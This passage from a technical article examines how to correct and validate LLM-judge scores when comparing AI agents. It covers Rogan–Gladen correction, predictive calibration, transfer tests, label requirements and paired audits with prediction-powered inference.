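The second term is the shrinkage that any imperfect judge causes. Applying the correction to B's judged rate gives (FPR + J × p + d − FPR) / J, which is p + d / J. If the team knows A's true rate from its labels, the error in the corrected comparison is

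carried-over error = d / J.

So the correction eliminates the shrinkage but enlarges the differential error, because it divides that error by a number smaller than 1. Jiapeng Li presents these identities as restatements of known results about measurement error. The outcome depends on how large d and the true gap are, and on how good the judge was on A.

Three cases show the effect. The TPR is 90% on both agents in all of them, and A always succeeds 60% of the time.

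| | B's true rate | FPR on A, on B | Judged rates of A, B | True gap | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 80% | 20%, 20% | 62%, 76% | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| More lenient on B | 60% | 20%, 35% | 62%, 68% | 0 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Weak judge, more lenient on B | 60% | 60%, 75% | 78%, 84% | 0 | 6 | 20 |

In the second case the agents are equally good, so there is no shrinkage to remove. The raw comparison wrongly favours B by 6 points, and the correction increases that error to 6 / 0.70, or 8.6 points. In the third case the judge's leniency towards B grows by the same 15 points and the raw error is again 6 points, but J is only 0.30 on A's work, so the correction increases the error to 6 / 0.30, or 20 points. A team could not tell from the raw scores that the correction would add much more error in the third case than in the second.

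The formulas also imply that the corrected gap is the judged gap divided by J, so the correction can't change which agent is ahead. It enlarges the lead, which makes the error worse if the judge has picked the wrong winner or already overstates the right winner's lead. The correction helps only when the judged gap favors the better agent and is less than 2J / (1 + J) times the true gap. That limit is 82% of the true gap for a J of 0.70 and 46% for a J of 0.30.

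This matters for upgrades, because the coding judges in the previous section were more lenient towards stronger agents. Suppose B truly succeeds 70% of the time and the FPR rises from 20% to 35%. Shrinkage alone would reduce B's 10-point lead to 7, but the extra leniency adds 4.5, so the judged lead is 11.5 points. The two errors nearly cancel, but the carried-over correction removes only the shrinkage, which raises the estimated lead to 16.4 points.

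Fiedler shows that any method which calibrates on one model's labels and compares judged rates must divide the judged gap by J to be correct when the judge's error rates are the same for both models. This is because such a judge shrinks the true gap by a factor of J. The only way to avoid this division is to use labels from both models.

### Calibration that predicts success from the verdict

Rogan and Gladen's correction uses the chance of a verdict given whether the work is correct. Many teams instead calibrate by estimating the chance that work is correct given the verdict or score. The judge accepted 620 of A's 1,000 attempts, and 540 of those, or 87%, were successes. Of the 380 it rejected, 60, or 16%, were successes. To estimate B's success rate, a team can count each of B's accepted attempts as 0.87 of a success and each rejected one as 0.16. If the judge gives a probability instead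 of a verdict, the team fits a curve that converts scores into chances of success. The retailer did something similar when it revised its prompt until the scores matched the staff's marks.

This *predictive calibration* requires a different quantity to stay constant. If B succeeds 80% of the time and the judge's error rates are unchanged, the judge accepts 76% of B's attempts, so the estimate is 0.76 × 0.87 + 0.24 × 0.16, or about 70%. That is 10 points too low, in a case where the Rogan–Gladen correction was exact. Because B succeeds more often, 95% of its accepted attempts and 33% of its rejected ones are real successes, rather than the 87% and 16% the estimate assumes.

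Bayes' rule shows why the two assumptions conflict:

share of accepted work that is correct = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If TPR and FPR stay fixed while the success rate p changes, this share changes too, unless the judge never accepts a failure. The corresponding share for rejected work also changes, unless the judge never rejects a success. So if an imperfect judge has the same error rates on two agents with different success rates, its acceptances and rejections can't both be as reliable for one agent as for the other. For predictive calibration to hold for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the TPR would have to rise from 90% to 98% and the FPR from 20% to 58%.

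The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which widens the judged gap between A and B, whereas predictive calibration narrows it further by pulling every new agent's estimate towards A's success rate. The weak judge in the table gave B a judged rate of 84% when B truly succeeded 60% of the time and the FPR had risen to 75%. It would also give 84% to a B that truly succeeded 80% of the time with unchanged error rates. The correction estimates 80% in both cases, and predictive calibration estimates 63%. Each method is therefore within 3 points of the truth in one case and off by at least 17 in the other. Having the judge score more of B's work would not show which case applies, because the judged rate would be 84% in both.

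*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general version of this for probability scores. No method given labelled old data and unlabelled new data can guarantee that its probabilities are correct on the new data. For some pairs of situations that look identical without labels, any method has an average calibration error of at least 25 percentage points in at least one of the two.

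Similar success rates don't guarantee that a calibration will carry over. Afrin and Shihab tested this by fitting calibration curves on one kind of task and using them on another, in 1,176 combinations of tasks, judges and answering models. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks was only weakly related to how well the curve carried over. The correlation was 0.25 with one answering model, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.09 with another. They also constructed two hypothetical targets with the same scores and the same accuracy gap from the original data. The same curve has a calibration error of 0 on one target and 50 points on the other. Their experiments moved curves between tasks instead of agents, and most of the judges were small models, so the correlations may be different for an agent upgrade, but the constructed example doesn't depend on those conditions.

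Predictive calibration can carry over between similar systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five versions of a chat system on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They fitted a curve from judge scores to reference labels on the base version, optionally adjusting for response length, and applied it to the other four. The error in a version's average score is the average difference between its labels and the curve's predictions. The curve passed a test for this error on a near-copy of the base system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed on a version designed to be unhelpful, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions, a large gap given that the paper's example of a system's value is 0.72.

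Those three passes are encouraging because ordinary upgrades look more like the premium model than like a deliberately unhelpful one. But the systems produced single answers, and the reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people. If GPT-5 shares some of the judge's preferences, the curve will appear to carry over better than it would against human labels. Even when the average difference is zero, a given score may not mean the same thing as before, because overestimates at some scores can cancel underestimates at others.

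### The correction on exam answers

Fiedler tested the carried-over correction on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the existing model with labels, and Gemma 3 12B served as an unlabelled challenger. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and used them to correct both models' scores on the rest.

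The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
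| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

The corrected gap was further from the truth than the raw gap in all eight rows. These are close pairs, so there was little shrinkage to remove and most of each judged gap was error. In the two rows where the raw gap was almost exactly right, the judge had misjudged both models by similar amounts in the same direction. Those errors happened to cancel in the raw gap, but no longer did after dividing by J. The eight rows share the same two models and two judges, so they are not independent tests. In law with Mistral Large as judge and in engineering with Gemma 4 31B, the corrected intervals were wide enough to include the true gap.

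The correction failed in biology because the judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The correction applied Qwen's 99% to both models, so the correct answers that the judge missed lowered Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. The estimate was 24%, when the true figure was 77%. The 95% interval for the gap between the two models ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a team that relied on it would have confidently picked the wrong model as the better one.

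Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's answers still left the comparison uninformative. The estimated gap was −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, which greatly magnified small sampling errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction isn't useful when a judge can barely distinguish an agent's successes from its failures, whichever agent the labels come from.

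A team that measured J on both models would have foreseen the problem in biology but might have missed it in mathematics. There, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 on Gemma 3 and 0.52 on Qwen, while Gemma 4 31B's J was nearly the same on both. For each judge, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the corrected comparison put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded a tie, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

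A difference that sampling error could explain may still be real, and the correction amplifies whatever part of it is real. When Fiedler checked this for Mistral Large in mathematics, the correction underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy by 7.3 points, and the measured differences in error rates account for 5.4 of those points. Comparing J across agents is also not enough to estimate d. If TPR and FPR both rise by 5 points, J doesn't change, but d is 5 points at any success rate. Mistral Large's TPR in mathematics was 6 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J included zero.

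Fiedler's simulations indicate how large a change in J does serious damage. Two simulated models differed by 5 points in true accuracy, and J was 0.3 on the first. When J was also 0.3 on the second, shrinkage already biased the raw comparison. As J on the second model rose, the error in the corrected comparison grew steadily. By the time J reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often. Real judges behave less simply than the simulated one, which was equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, so the crossover point would be different elsewhere.

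### The correction on agents' work

Jiapeng Li tested the same correction on coding, web and customer-service agents. The coding comparisons most resemble an ordinary upgrade decision. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive or closely related agent configurations, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 running on the same program. For each pair, Li calculated each judge's error rates on the older configuration's labelled patches and used them to correct the newer configuration's score. With three judges, this made 60 comparisons. Li set corrected rates below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%.

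| Work | Mean raw error (points) | Mean error after correction (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, three judges | 3.8 | 19.5 | 5.2 |
| AgentRewardBench, 15 evaluators | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.55 |
| τ-bench airline, four judges | about 7 | 28 | 4.0 |
| τ-bench retail, four judges | about 11 | 46 | 4.1 |

On SWE-bench, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' J values on these agents were typically only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied the judged gaps by roughly three to five. The raw comparisons already overstated the improvement from the older configuration to the newer one by 2.8 points on average, because leniency towards the newer agents more than offset the shrinkage. In the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the improvement was 4 points according to the tests and 10 to 16 according to the judges. With a J of 0.30, the correction would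 turn a judged gap of 13 points into 43. Added to Opus 4's success rate of about 69%, that would put Opus 4.5's at 112%.

Impossible rates like this are a warning sign that takes no extra work to check. The formula gives a result between 0% and 100% only if B's judged rate lies between the FPR and TPR measured on A, and that range is narrow when the judge is weak. The corrected rate fell below 0% or above 100% in 35% of the SWE-bench comparisons and 75% of those on τ-bench retail. When this happens, either the error rates have changed or the samples are too small for the correction, and the team should not simply cap the result and report it. A corrected rate between 0% and 100% can still be wrong. When Li left out the SWE-bench comparisons with impossible rates, the correction still multiplied the error by five.

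Changes in the judge's error rates explain only part of the increase. The correction also amplifies sampling noise, and for close pairs it removes little shrinkage, so it can increase the error even when the judge treats every agent alike. To estimate this effect, Li simulated evaluators without differential error in two ways. One simulation shuffled a judge's verdicts among agents with the same outcome on the same task, which kept some tasks harder to judge than others. The other drew each verdict at random using the judge's overall error rates.

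For SWE-bench, the correction multiplied the simulated evaluators' errors by 1.7 and 1.5 on average, so it would probably have increased error on these close pairs even with an impartial evaluator. The observed factor was much larger, at 5.2, and was higher than in any of the 400 simulations. On AgentRewardBench, the simulated factors were 0.85 and 1.0, so an impartial evaluator's correction would have helped slightly or made no difference. The observed factor was 1.55, again above every simulated value. This is good evidence that the judges' error rates changed between agents and that the change caused much of the added error.

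The other results need more caution. On τ-bench, the correction made all 16 comparisons worse, but an agent's four attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Li's simulations don't account for this, so there is no baseline for judging how much of the fourfold increase is noise. J was as low as 0.11 for one judge, and at that level noise alone could badly distort the corrected score. The size of the SWE-bench increase is also uncertain. When Li resampled the tasks to calculate a confidence interval, a quarter of the resamples gave at least one older agent a J of zero or below, which made the correction undefined.

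The damage also varied a lot by judge. On the coding patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before it dropped out, the correction raised its mean error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For the three judges that graded every patch, the correction raised errors from 2.9–5.1 points to 16.5–21.8. A higher J or a smaller change in error rates would explain Claude's smaller increase. The missing verdicts may also have contributed, but the other three judges still did much worse on the same subset. The correction made only 58% of the AgentRewardBench comparisons worse, so a carried-over correction does not always fail badly.

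The ratio of corrected to raw error can also look reassuring when the correction is no more accurate. Li simulated six agents of increasing ability and a judge whose FPR rose with ability, and the correction multiplied the error by 1.57. When the FPR fell with ability, the factor was 1.01, but only because the judge's bias and the shrinkage now acted in the same direction and made the raw comparison as bad as the corrected one.

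To find out whether the correction is safe for B, a team needs reference labels for some of B's work. Fiedler points out that this removes part of the saving that made reuse attractive. With those labels, the team can also measure the judge's error rates on B directly instead of assuming that A's still apply.

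## Testing transfer with labelled outputs from the second agent

To test whether a judge calibrated on agent A can be trusted on agent B, a team has to label some of B's attempts and measure the judge's errors on them. A few dozen labels are enough to reveal that a judge fails badly on B. It takes hundreds to show that the judge's error rates on B are close enough to its rates on A for the team to reuse them, and sometimes so many that the team could measure B's success rate from the labels alone.

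### Why overall agreement hides the problem

Teams often validate a judge by collecting labelled attempts from several agents and reporting how often the judge's verdict matches the label. Suppose A and B each succeed on 60 of 100 labelled attempts, and the judge's only errors are rejecting 15 of A's successes and accepting 15 of B's failures. The judge agrees with the labels 85% of the time on each agent and overall, yet it gives A a judged success rate of 45% and B one of 75%. Reporting agreement separately for each agent would not reveal this difference in errors, so the team needs the judge's TPR and FPR on each agent.

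A validation study can easily have too few labels to estimate a judge's false positive rate (FPR) precisely for each agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that use tools based on images a user sends during a conversation, and scored them partly with a model judge. Suppose people checked such a judge on 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agents. Even the best model on the benchmark succeeded less than half the time, so an agent might succeed on 8 of its 20 trajectories and fail on 12. If the judge accepted 3 of the 12 failures, its FPR on that agent would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 53%. Pooling all five agents at the same rates would narrow the interval to between 16% and 37%, but that interval describes the average over the five, so it wouldn't help someone choose between two of them.

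### Fixing the standard and the tolerance

Before looking at any of B's scores, the team should decide what counts as a success, including for behaviour that A never showed. Otherwise the labels may be based on a different standard from the judge's, as they were on τ-bench, where GPT-6 Sol enforced a rule about tool calls that the database check didn't cover.

The labelling standard also has to be the same for both agents. If the retailer's staff labelled A's conversations months ago and have since become stricter, the judge will appear more lenient on B than it was on A, although only the staff have changed. Relabelling some of A's conversations along with B's would reveal this shift.

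The team then has to decide how large an error it can tolerate. Suppose the retailer expects B to fail about 40% of the time and can accept 2 points of error in B's judged rate from a change in the judge's error rates. By the formula for d in the previous section, a 5-point change in FPR alone would cause that much error (5 × 0.4 = 2), and so would a 3.3-point change in TPR alone. If the retailer intends to apply A's correction to B's score, dividing by a J of 0.70 enlarges the error, so the limit on the change in FPR falls to 3.5 points. Statisticians call such a limit an *equivalence margin*. The team should base it on the decision and set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always choose a margin that the results satisfy.

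### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample of B's attempts has to be random. If staff label the conversations that look suspicious, or the ones customers complained about, they learn the judge's error rates only on those conversations. According to the documentation for *CJE*, the software that accompanies Landesberg and Narayan's paper, hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison without warning.

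Labelling only the attempts that the judge accepted doesn't work either. Suppose the judge accepts 680 of B's 1,000 attempts, and 140 of those 680 are failures. The sample would show that about 21% of accepted attempts are failures, but the FPR also depends on how many failures the judge rejected. A team can still sample accepted and rejected attempts at different rates if it records the rates and weights the results. If it labels 80% of accepted attempts and 20% of rejected ones, each labelled attempt counts 1.25 times in the accepted group and 5 times in the rejected group.

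Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 labels spread over 400 tasks carry more information than 400 labels spread over 100 tasks. Jiapeng Li therefore resamples whole tasks when calculating confidence intervals, because treating repeated attempts as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

Labellers should not know which agent produced an attempt or what verdict the judge gave. A labeller who has just read the judge's confident explanation of why a conversation succeeded will probably look less hard for a failure, which makes the judge's measured error rates too low. Removing the agents' names and mixing both agents' attempts in random order mostly hides which agent produced each one, though an agent's style may still reveal it.

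### Estimating the error rates and the change in J

Suppose the retailer labels 345 attempts by each agent and gets these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 186 of 207 | 186 of 207 |
| TPR | 90% (85 to 93) | 90% (85 to 93) |
| Failures accepted | 28 of 138 | 48 of 138 |
| FPR | 20% (14 to 28) | 35% (27 to 43) |
| J | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.64) |

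The FPR is 14.5 points higher on B, with an interval from 4 to 25 points, so the judge's error rates have almost certainly changed. At a 40% failure rate, the change adds 5.8 points to B's judged rate. The interval for that increase is 1.6 to 10 points, so it is less certain that the increase exceeds the retailer's limit of 2 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the change in J with a confidence interval, before relying on a shared correction. The team can calculate the interval with a bootstrap, which means redrawing its labelled attempts at random with replacement, recalculating the change in J, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. An interval that excludes zero is good evidence against reuse. Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for reuse but not sufficient. For one judge marking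 mathematics answers, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which is compatible with no change but also with losing almost half of the judge's original J of 0.52.

The change in J should not be the only test. It misses an equal rise in TPR and FPR, and it can be less sensitive than a test on one rate. With the retailer's sample sizes, a test on FPR would detect a real rise in FPR from 20% to 35% about 80% of the time, but a test on J would detect it only about 70% of the time, because J also includes the sampling noise in TPR.

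### Tests that hold the task constant

The overall rates can differ because the judge treats B's work differently or because B fails on different tasks. To tell these apart, a team can compare A's and B's attempts at the same task when both had the same outcome.

McNemar's test compares the judge's false positive rates on two agents that attempted the same tasks. The team takes the tasks that both agents failed and keeps those where the judge accepted only one of the two attempts. If the judge treats the agents alike, the accepted attempt is equally likely to be A's or B's. Suppose both agents failed 100 tasks, and the judge accepted only A's attempt on 13 of them and only B's on 28. If the judge treated the agents alike, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The same test on tasks that both agents solved compares the true positive rates.

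Pairing saves labels if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both agents' attempts at a task. If the judge's FPR is 20% on one agent and 35% on the other, and its errors on the two are uncorrelated, McNemar's test needs about 137 tasks that both agents failed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the web-agent data, Jiapeng Li found a median correlation of 0.22 between a judge's errors on two agents' attempts at the same task. At that correlation, about 107 tasks would be enough. The saving is modest, and the team has to find tasks that both agents failed.

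With more than two agents, a team can test whether the judge treats them alike by shuffling the agents' names. If it does, the shuffled data should look like the real data. The team groups the attempts by task and reference label, so one group might hold seven agents' failed attempts at a single task, and reassigns the names at random within each group. For each agent, it calculates the difference between the number of accepted attempts and the number expected from the acceptance rates in that agent's groups. It adds up the squared differences, scaled by the number of attempts, and compares the total with the totals from thousands of shuffles. Groups with only one agent, or with the same verdict on every attempt, contribute nothing.

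This calculation needs to count successes and failures separately. Jiapeng Li's original version combined them, and a methodological review pointed out that it would work mainly when the agents that succeed more often also get more of their failures accepted. Counting them separately allows the test to detect departures in either direction. For each of the three coding judges, none of 9,999 shuffles produced a total as large as the real one. On the web data, with only four agents, the test detected a difference for 5 of 15 evaluators after an adjustment for the number of tests.

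A's correction may be unsafe for B even if the judge passes these tests. A judge that is more lenient on hard tasks, whichever agent did them, would pass both. But its overall FPR, which the correction uses, would be higher on an agent that fails mostly on hard tasks.

Even a fully labelled benchmark can leave sizeable errors undetected. Jiapeng Li had test results for every coding agent on 250 issues. In a typical comparison of two versions, differential error had to be about 8.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, yet half of the version pairs differed in true success by less than 5 points. The analysis still detected differential error in 32 of 60 comparisons, whereas a judge whose errors depended only on the task and outcome would have led to detections in about 1% of comparisons.

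### Leaving one agent out

A team with labels from several agents can test how well a calibration transfers by fitting it on all the agents but one, measuring its error on the one left out, and repeating this for each agent in turn. Jiapeng Li cites one such result, by Huang (2026). On the web-agent data, calibrating weak evaluators brought their probabilities closer to the true outcomes even for the agent left out. This supports reuse, but weak evaluators have a lot of room for improvement, and a calibration that improves on the raw scores can still misstate an agent's success rate by several percentage points.

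The number of agents limits what this test can show, however many attempts the team has labelled. If the calibration works on all five agents tested, it could still fail on up to 45% of agents from the same population, at the 95% confidence level. That bound applies to the next agent only if it is a random draw from that population, which it rarely is. The next agent is usually meant to be stronger than its predecessors, and the coding judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. The result with the newest or strongest agent held out is therefore more informative than the average over all agents.

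### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, combines predictive calibration with a test of whether the calibration transfers. It fits a curve that predicts labels from judge scores, using a random sample of one system's responses. The curve never falls as the score rises, and its average prediction on the sample equals the average label.

For each new system, the team labels a further random sample and subtracts the curve's prediction from each label to get the *residual*:

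mean residual = mean label − mean prediction.

If the residuals average zero across the system's responses, the curve gives the right average score for that system, even if it is wrong about individual responses. The transfer test is an ordinary t-test of whether the mean residual is zero. Because errors at high and low scores can cancel out, Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking residuals within ten score bands when more than the average matters.

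In the chat experiment from the previous section, the curve passed this test for three ordinary variants of the base system but failed for the deliberately unhelpful one, overestimating its score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That system's corrected score was about 0.48 and the others scored about 0.75, so it still clearly ranked last. In such a case, Landesberg and Narayan would keep the ranking but not report a score for the system for which the curve failed.

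Each of the four tests uses a threshold of 1.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5% if the curve holds for all four systems. A stricter threshold also makes a test more likely to pass a system that should fail. The results, one large failure detected and three passes, give little evidence of how often the test would miss a moderate error.

GPT-5 produced the reference labels with the same grading prompt as the judge, GPT-4.1 nano, which is from the same company. Any bias the two models share would not show up in the residuals.

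A smaller experiment on programming problems used unit tests as the reference, with GPT-4o mini estimating the chance that each program would pass. The curve fitted on GPT-4o passed the transfer test for two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts, but it overestimated the pass rate of GPT-4o mini by 6.5 percentage points and that of a deliberately buggy version by 28. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error on GPT-4o mini to the model judging its own work, but a simpler explanation may be the difference in pass rates. GPT-4o passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 80.9%, a gap of 6.5 points that matches the overestimate. The buggy version was 31.4 points behind GPT-4o, while the two versions that passed the transfer test had almost the same pass rate as the original.

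These are roughly the residuals to expect if the judge could hardly tell working programs from broken ones and the curve predicted GPT-4o's own pass rate for every system. The paper gives a J of 0.05 for code correctness, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the two passes show only that those systems were about as good as the original, and the judge would probably have missed a real decline in either of them. A team should check J along with the mean residual, since a nearly useless judge can pass whenever the new agent happens to succeed as often as the old one.

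### How many labels a test needs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. With pass-or-fail labels and a judge like the retailer's, residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.4. Fifty labels then give an 80% chance of detecting a mean error of about 16 points, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting an error of about 8 points. In the retailer's example, a curve fitted on A's verdicts would overestimate B's success rate by 4.3 points. An 80% chance of detecting that error would require about 700 labels, even if the curve were known exactly.

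In this example, a test on the FPR alone needs fewer labels because the judge's behaviour changes only on failures. But only failures count towards that test, and nobody knows which attempts are failures until they are labelled. The table follows the usual convention of a two-sided 5% test for detecting a difference and a 90% confidence interval for showing equivalence.

| Aim | Failures needed | Attempts to label at a 40% failure rate | Attempts to label at a 10% failure rate |
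|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 35% against 20%, both measured, with 80% power | 138 per agent | 345 per agent | 1,380 per agent |
| Detect 35% against a known 20%, with 80% power | 63 | 158 | 630 |
| Show that B's FPR is within 5 points of a known 20%, if the observed difference is zero | 174 | 435 | 1,740 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing this, if the true rates are equal | 549 | 1,373 | 5,490 |

The second row needs less than half as many labels from B and none from A because it assumes A's rate is known exactly, which is never the case. If the retailer estimated that rate from 300 conversations, about 120 of them failures, the estimate has a margin of error of 7 points. The number of failures needed also grows quickly as the difference between the agents shrinks. Detecting 25% against 20%, with both rates measured, takes about 1,094 failures per agent.

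Strong agents require the most labelling to test because they rarely fail. The best coding agent in Jiapeng Li's study solved 77.6% of 250 issues, leaving only 56 failures. If a judge accepted two-thirds of those failures, its false positive rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and reducing that margin would require more tasks.

The last two rows of the table require more labels than the first two because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. The two are easily confused, as in an example from an earlier version of Landesberg and Narayan's documentation for their software, *CJE*. A transfer test on 48 responses returns "PASS" with a mean error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. That result is compatible with overestimating or underestimating a system by 5 points, which is more than the difference between many pairs of agents.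 The current documentation lists "inconclusive" as a possible result and states that an interval including zero is not evidence of equality.

To show that the FPR is within a margin, the team needs the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. With 174 failures and an observed FPR of exactly 20%, the interval just fits between 15% and 25%, but an observed rate of 22% would push it outside. The team therefore needs 549 failures for a reasonable chance of success. If it also had to measure A's rate, it would need about twice as many failures from each agent. These counts are only for the FPR, and the team would have to check the TPR as well.

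A team that needs this many labels should consider whether it needs the judge at all. The 1,373 labels in the last row would be enough to estimate B's true success rate to within about 2.6 points without any judge. Certifying transfer is worthwhile only if the team will go on to score much more of B's work, for example every week for a year. Fiedler likewise expects the savings from a shared calibration to come in later evaluations, once the team has established stability for a particular judge and set of models. An upgraded B is a new agent, which the old test doesn't cover.

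### Signs that need no labels

Because labels are expensive, teams look for cheaper signs that a judge still works, such as whether B's scores have the same distribution as A's. A large shift is a good reason to investigate, but it may only mean that B is better. An unchanged distribution is also inconclusive, because the judge may grade B more leniently, which can offset a lower success rate. Checking that users' requests haven't changed doesn't help either, because, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, the new system can answer identical requests in a style that the judge overrates.

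Scores for B that are lower or higher than any in A's labelled sample can justify stopping, because the calibration curve has no data there. Landesberg and Narayan suggest reporting no absolute score when more than 5% of scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends. For the buggy programs, 31% of scores fell below the cutoff for the lowest tenth of GPT-4o's scores. But GPT-4o mini's programs also failed the transfer test, and checking scores this way would miss an agent whose failures get ordinary scores.

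*Suitability Filter* (2025) is more optimistic about unlabelled data. It describes a statistical method for checking whether a classifier's accuracy in use is more than a set margin below its accuracy on labelled test data. The method needs no new labels and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". A team could apply it to an evaluator that gives verdicts, since such an evaluator is a classifier.

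Any such method has to assume that something observable, such as the classifier's confidence, relates to correctness in the same way on the new data as on the old. Afrin and Shihab's pairs of identical-looking situations show that no guarantee is possible without this assumption. It may be reasonable when the same agent meets slightly different tasks. It is much less safe for a new agent, because a judge may assign B's plausible failures the same confidence it assigned A's successes, and the team can only find out by labelling B's outputs. Accuracy is also the wrong thing to certify if the team wants to compare success rates. The judge in this section's opening example was 85% accurate on both agents and scored them 30 points apart.

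### Reusing, recalibrating or declining to report

If the confidence interval for the error lies entirely within the margin, the team can reuse A's calibration for B on that kind of task. If it lies entirely outside, the team should recalibrate with B's labels. Adding the mean residual to B's score is the quickest fix, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting the curve because adding a constant corrects only the average.

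The interval will often overlap the limit, as the retailer's did. The retailer then has no basis for reusing the judge, but it can still estimate B's success rate from the labels alone. B succeeded on 207 of its 345 labelled attempts, which puts the rate at 60%, give or take 5 points. The retailer can report that estimate or use the same labels to recalibrate. Recalibration won't help much if J on B's work is close to zero, and then the labels are the only sound basis for a score.

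A team that can't label any of B's work should decline to give a success rate for it. If it has to report something, it can state how large a calibration error would overturn the result. The documentation for *CJE* gives a made-up example in which a new system scores 0.824 and the current one 0.786. Only the current system has labels, so the software marks the transfer as "not checked". It also reports that a calibration error of 0.038 would erase the new system's lead.

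## Comparing two agents when the evaluator's errors differ

A team can find out which of two agents is better without showing that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. It can get reference labels for both agents' work on a random sample of tasks and use those labels to estimate the difference. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimate more precise without biasing it. For two versions of an agent that are similar in quality, the gain in precision is small, and the team would often need to label more tasks than the benchmark contains.

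### The paired audit

Jiapeng Li recommends a *paired audit*. The team runs both agents on the same pool of tasks, draws some at random, and obtains a reference label for each agent's attempt at every task drawn. A task counts as +1 if only B succeeded, −1 if only A succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates B's lead.

Suppose the retailer runs both agents on 1,000 tasks and audits 200 of them. B alone succeeds on 30, A alone succeeds on 20, and the outcomes match on the other 150. B's estimated lead is (30 − 20) / 200, or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the agents' difference on these 1,000 tasks and about 7 for their difference on future tasks of the same kind. Both margins are larger than B's lead, so the retailer can't tell which agent is better even with 400 labels, 200 for each agent.

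Using the same tasks for both agents makes the comparison much more precise, because tasks that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. If the agents' success rates are 60% and 65%, labelling each agent on a separate sample of 200 tasks would give a margin of error of 9.5 points, instead of 7 with shared tasks.

### Adding the judge's verdicts

The retailer also has the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 tasks. A method called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses them to adjust for luck in the draw. The team scores the verdicts in the same way as the labels, so a task counts as +1 if the judge accepted only B's attempt and −1 if it accepted only A's. The estimate is then

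B's lead = labelled lead + λ × (judged lead on all tasks − judged lead on the audited tasks).

Suppose B leads by 9 points in the judge's scores on all 1,000 tasks but by 13 points on the 200 audited ones. The audited sample seems to favour B, so the labelled lead of 5 points is probably a little too high. With λ at 0.3, the estimate falls to 5 + 0.3 × (9 − 13), or 3.8 points.

The weight λ determines how strongly the verdicts affect the estimate. At 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and at 1 it is the original form of PPI. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) sets λ to the value that makes the confidence interval as narrow as possible. In a paired audit, this value is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the labelled differences from the judged ones. If the verdicts barely predict which agent did better, the slope is close to zero and the estimate depends almost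 entirely on the labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best-tuned PPI++ estimate of a single success rate from pass-or-fail verdicts has the smallest variance achievable in large samples. They also prove that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A team that has labels for an agent therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen on it, even with error rates measured on that agent.

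### Why the judge's bias cancels

The two judged leads in the formula come from the same judge scoring the same two agents. If the judge favours B by 10 points across the pool, it will also favour B by 10 points, on average, in a random sample from the pool. The bias cancels in the subtraction, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average.

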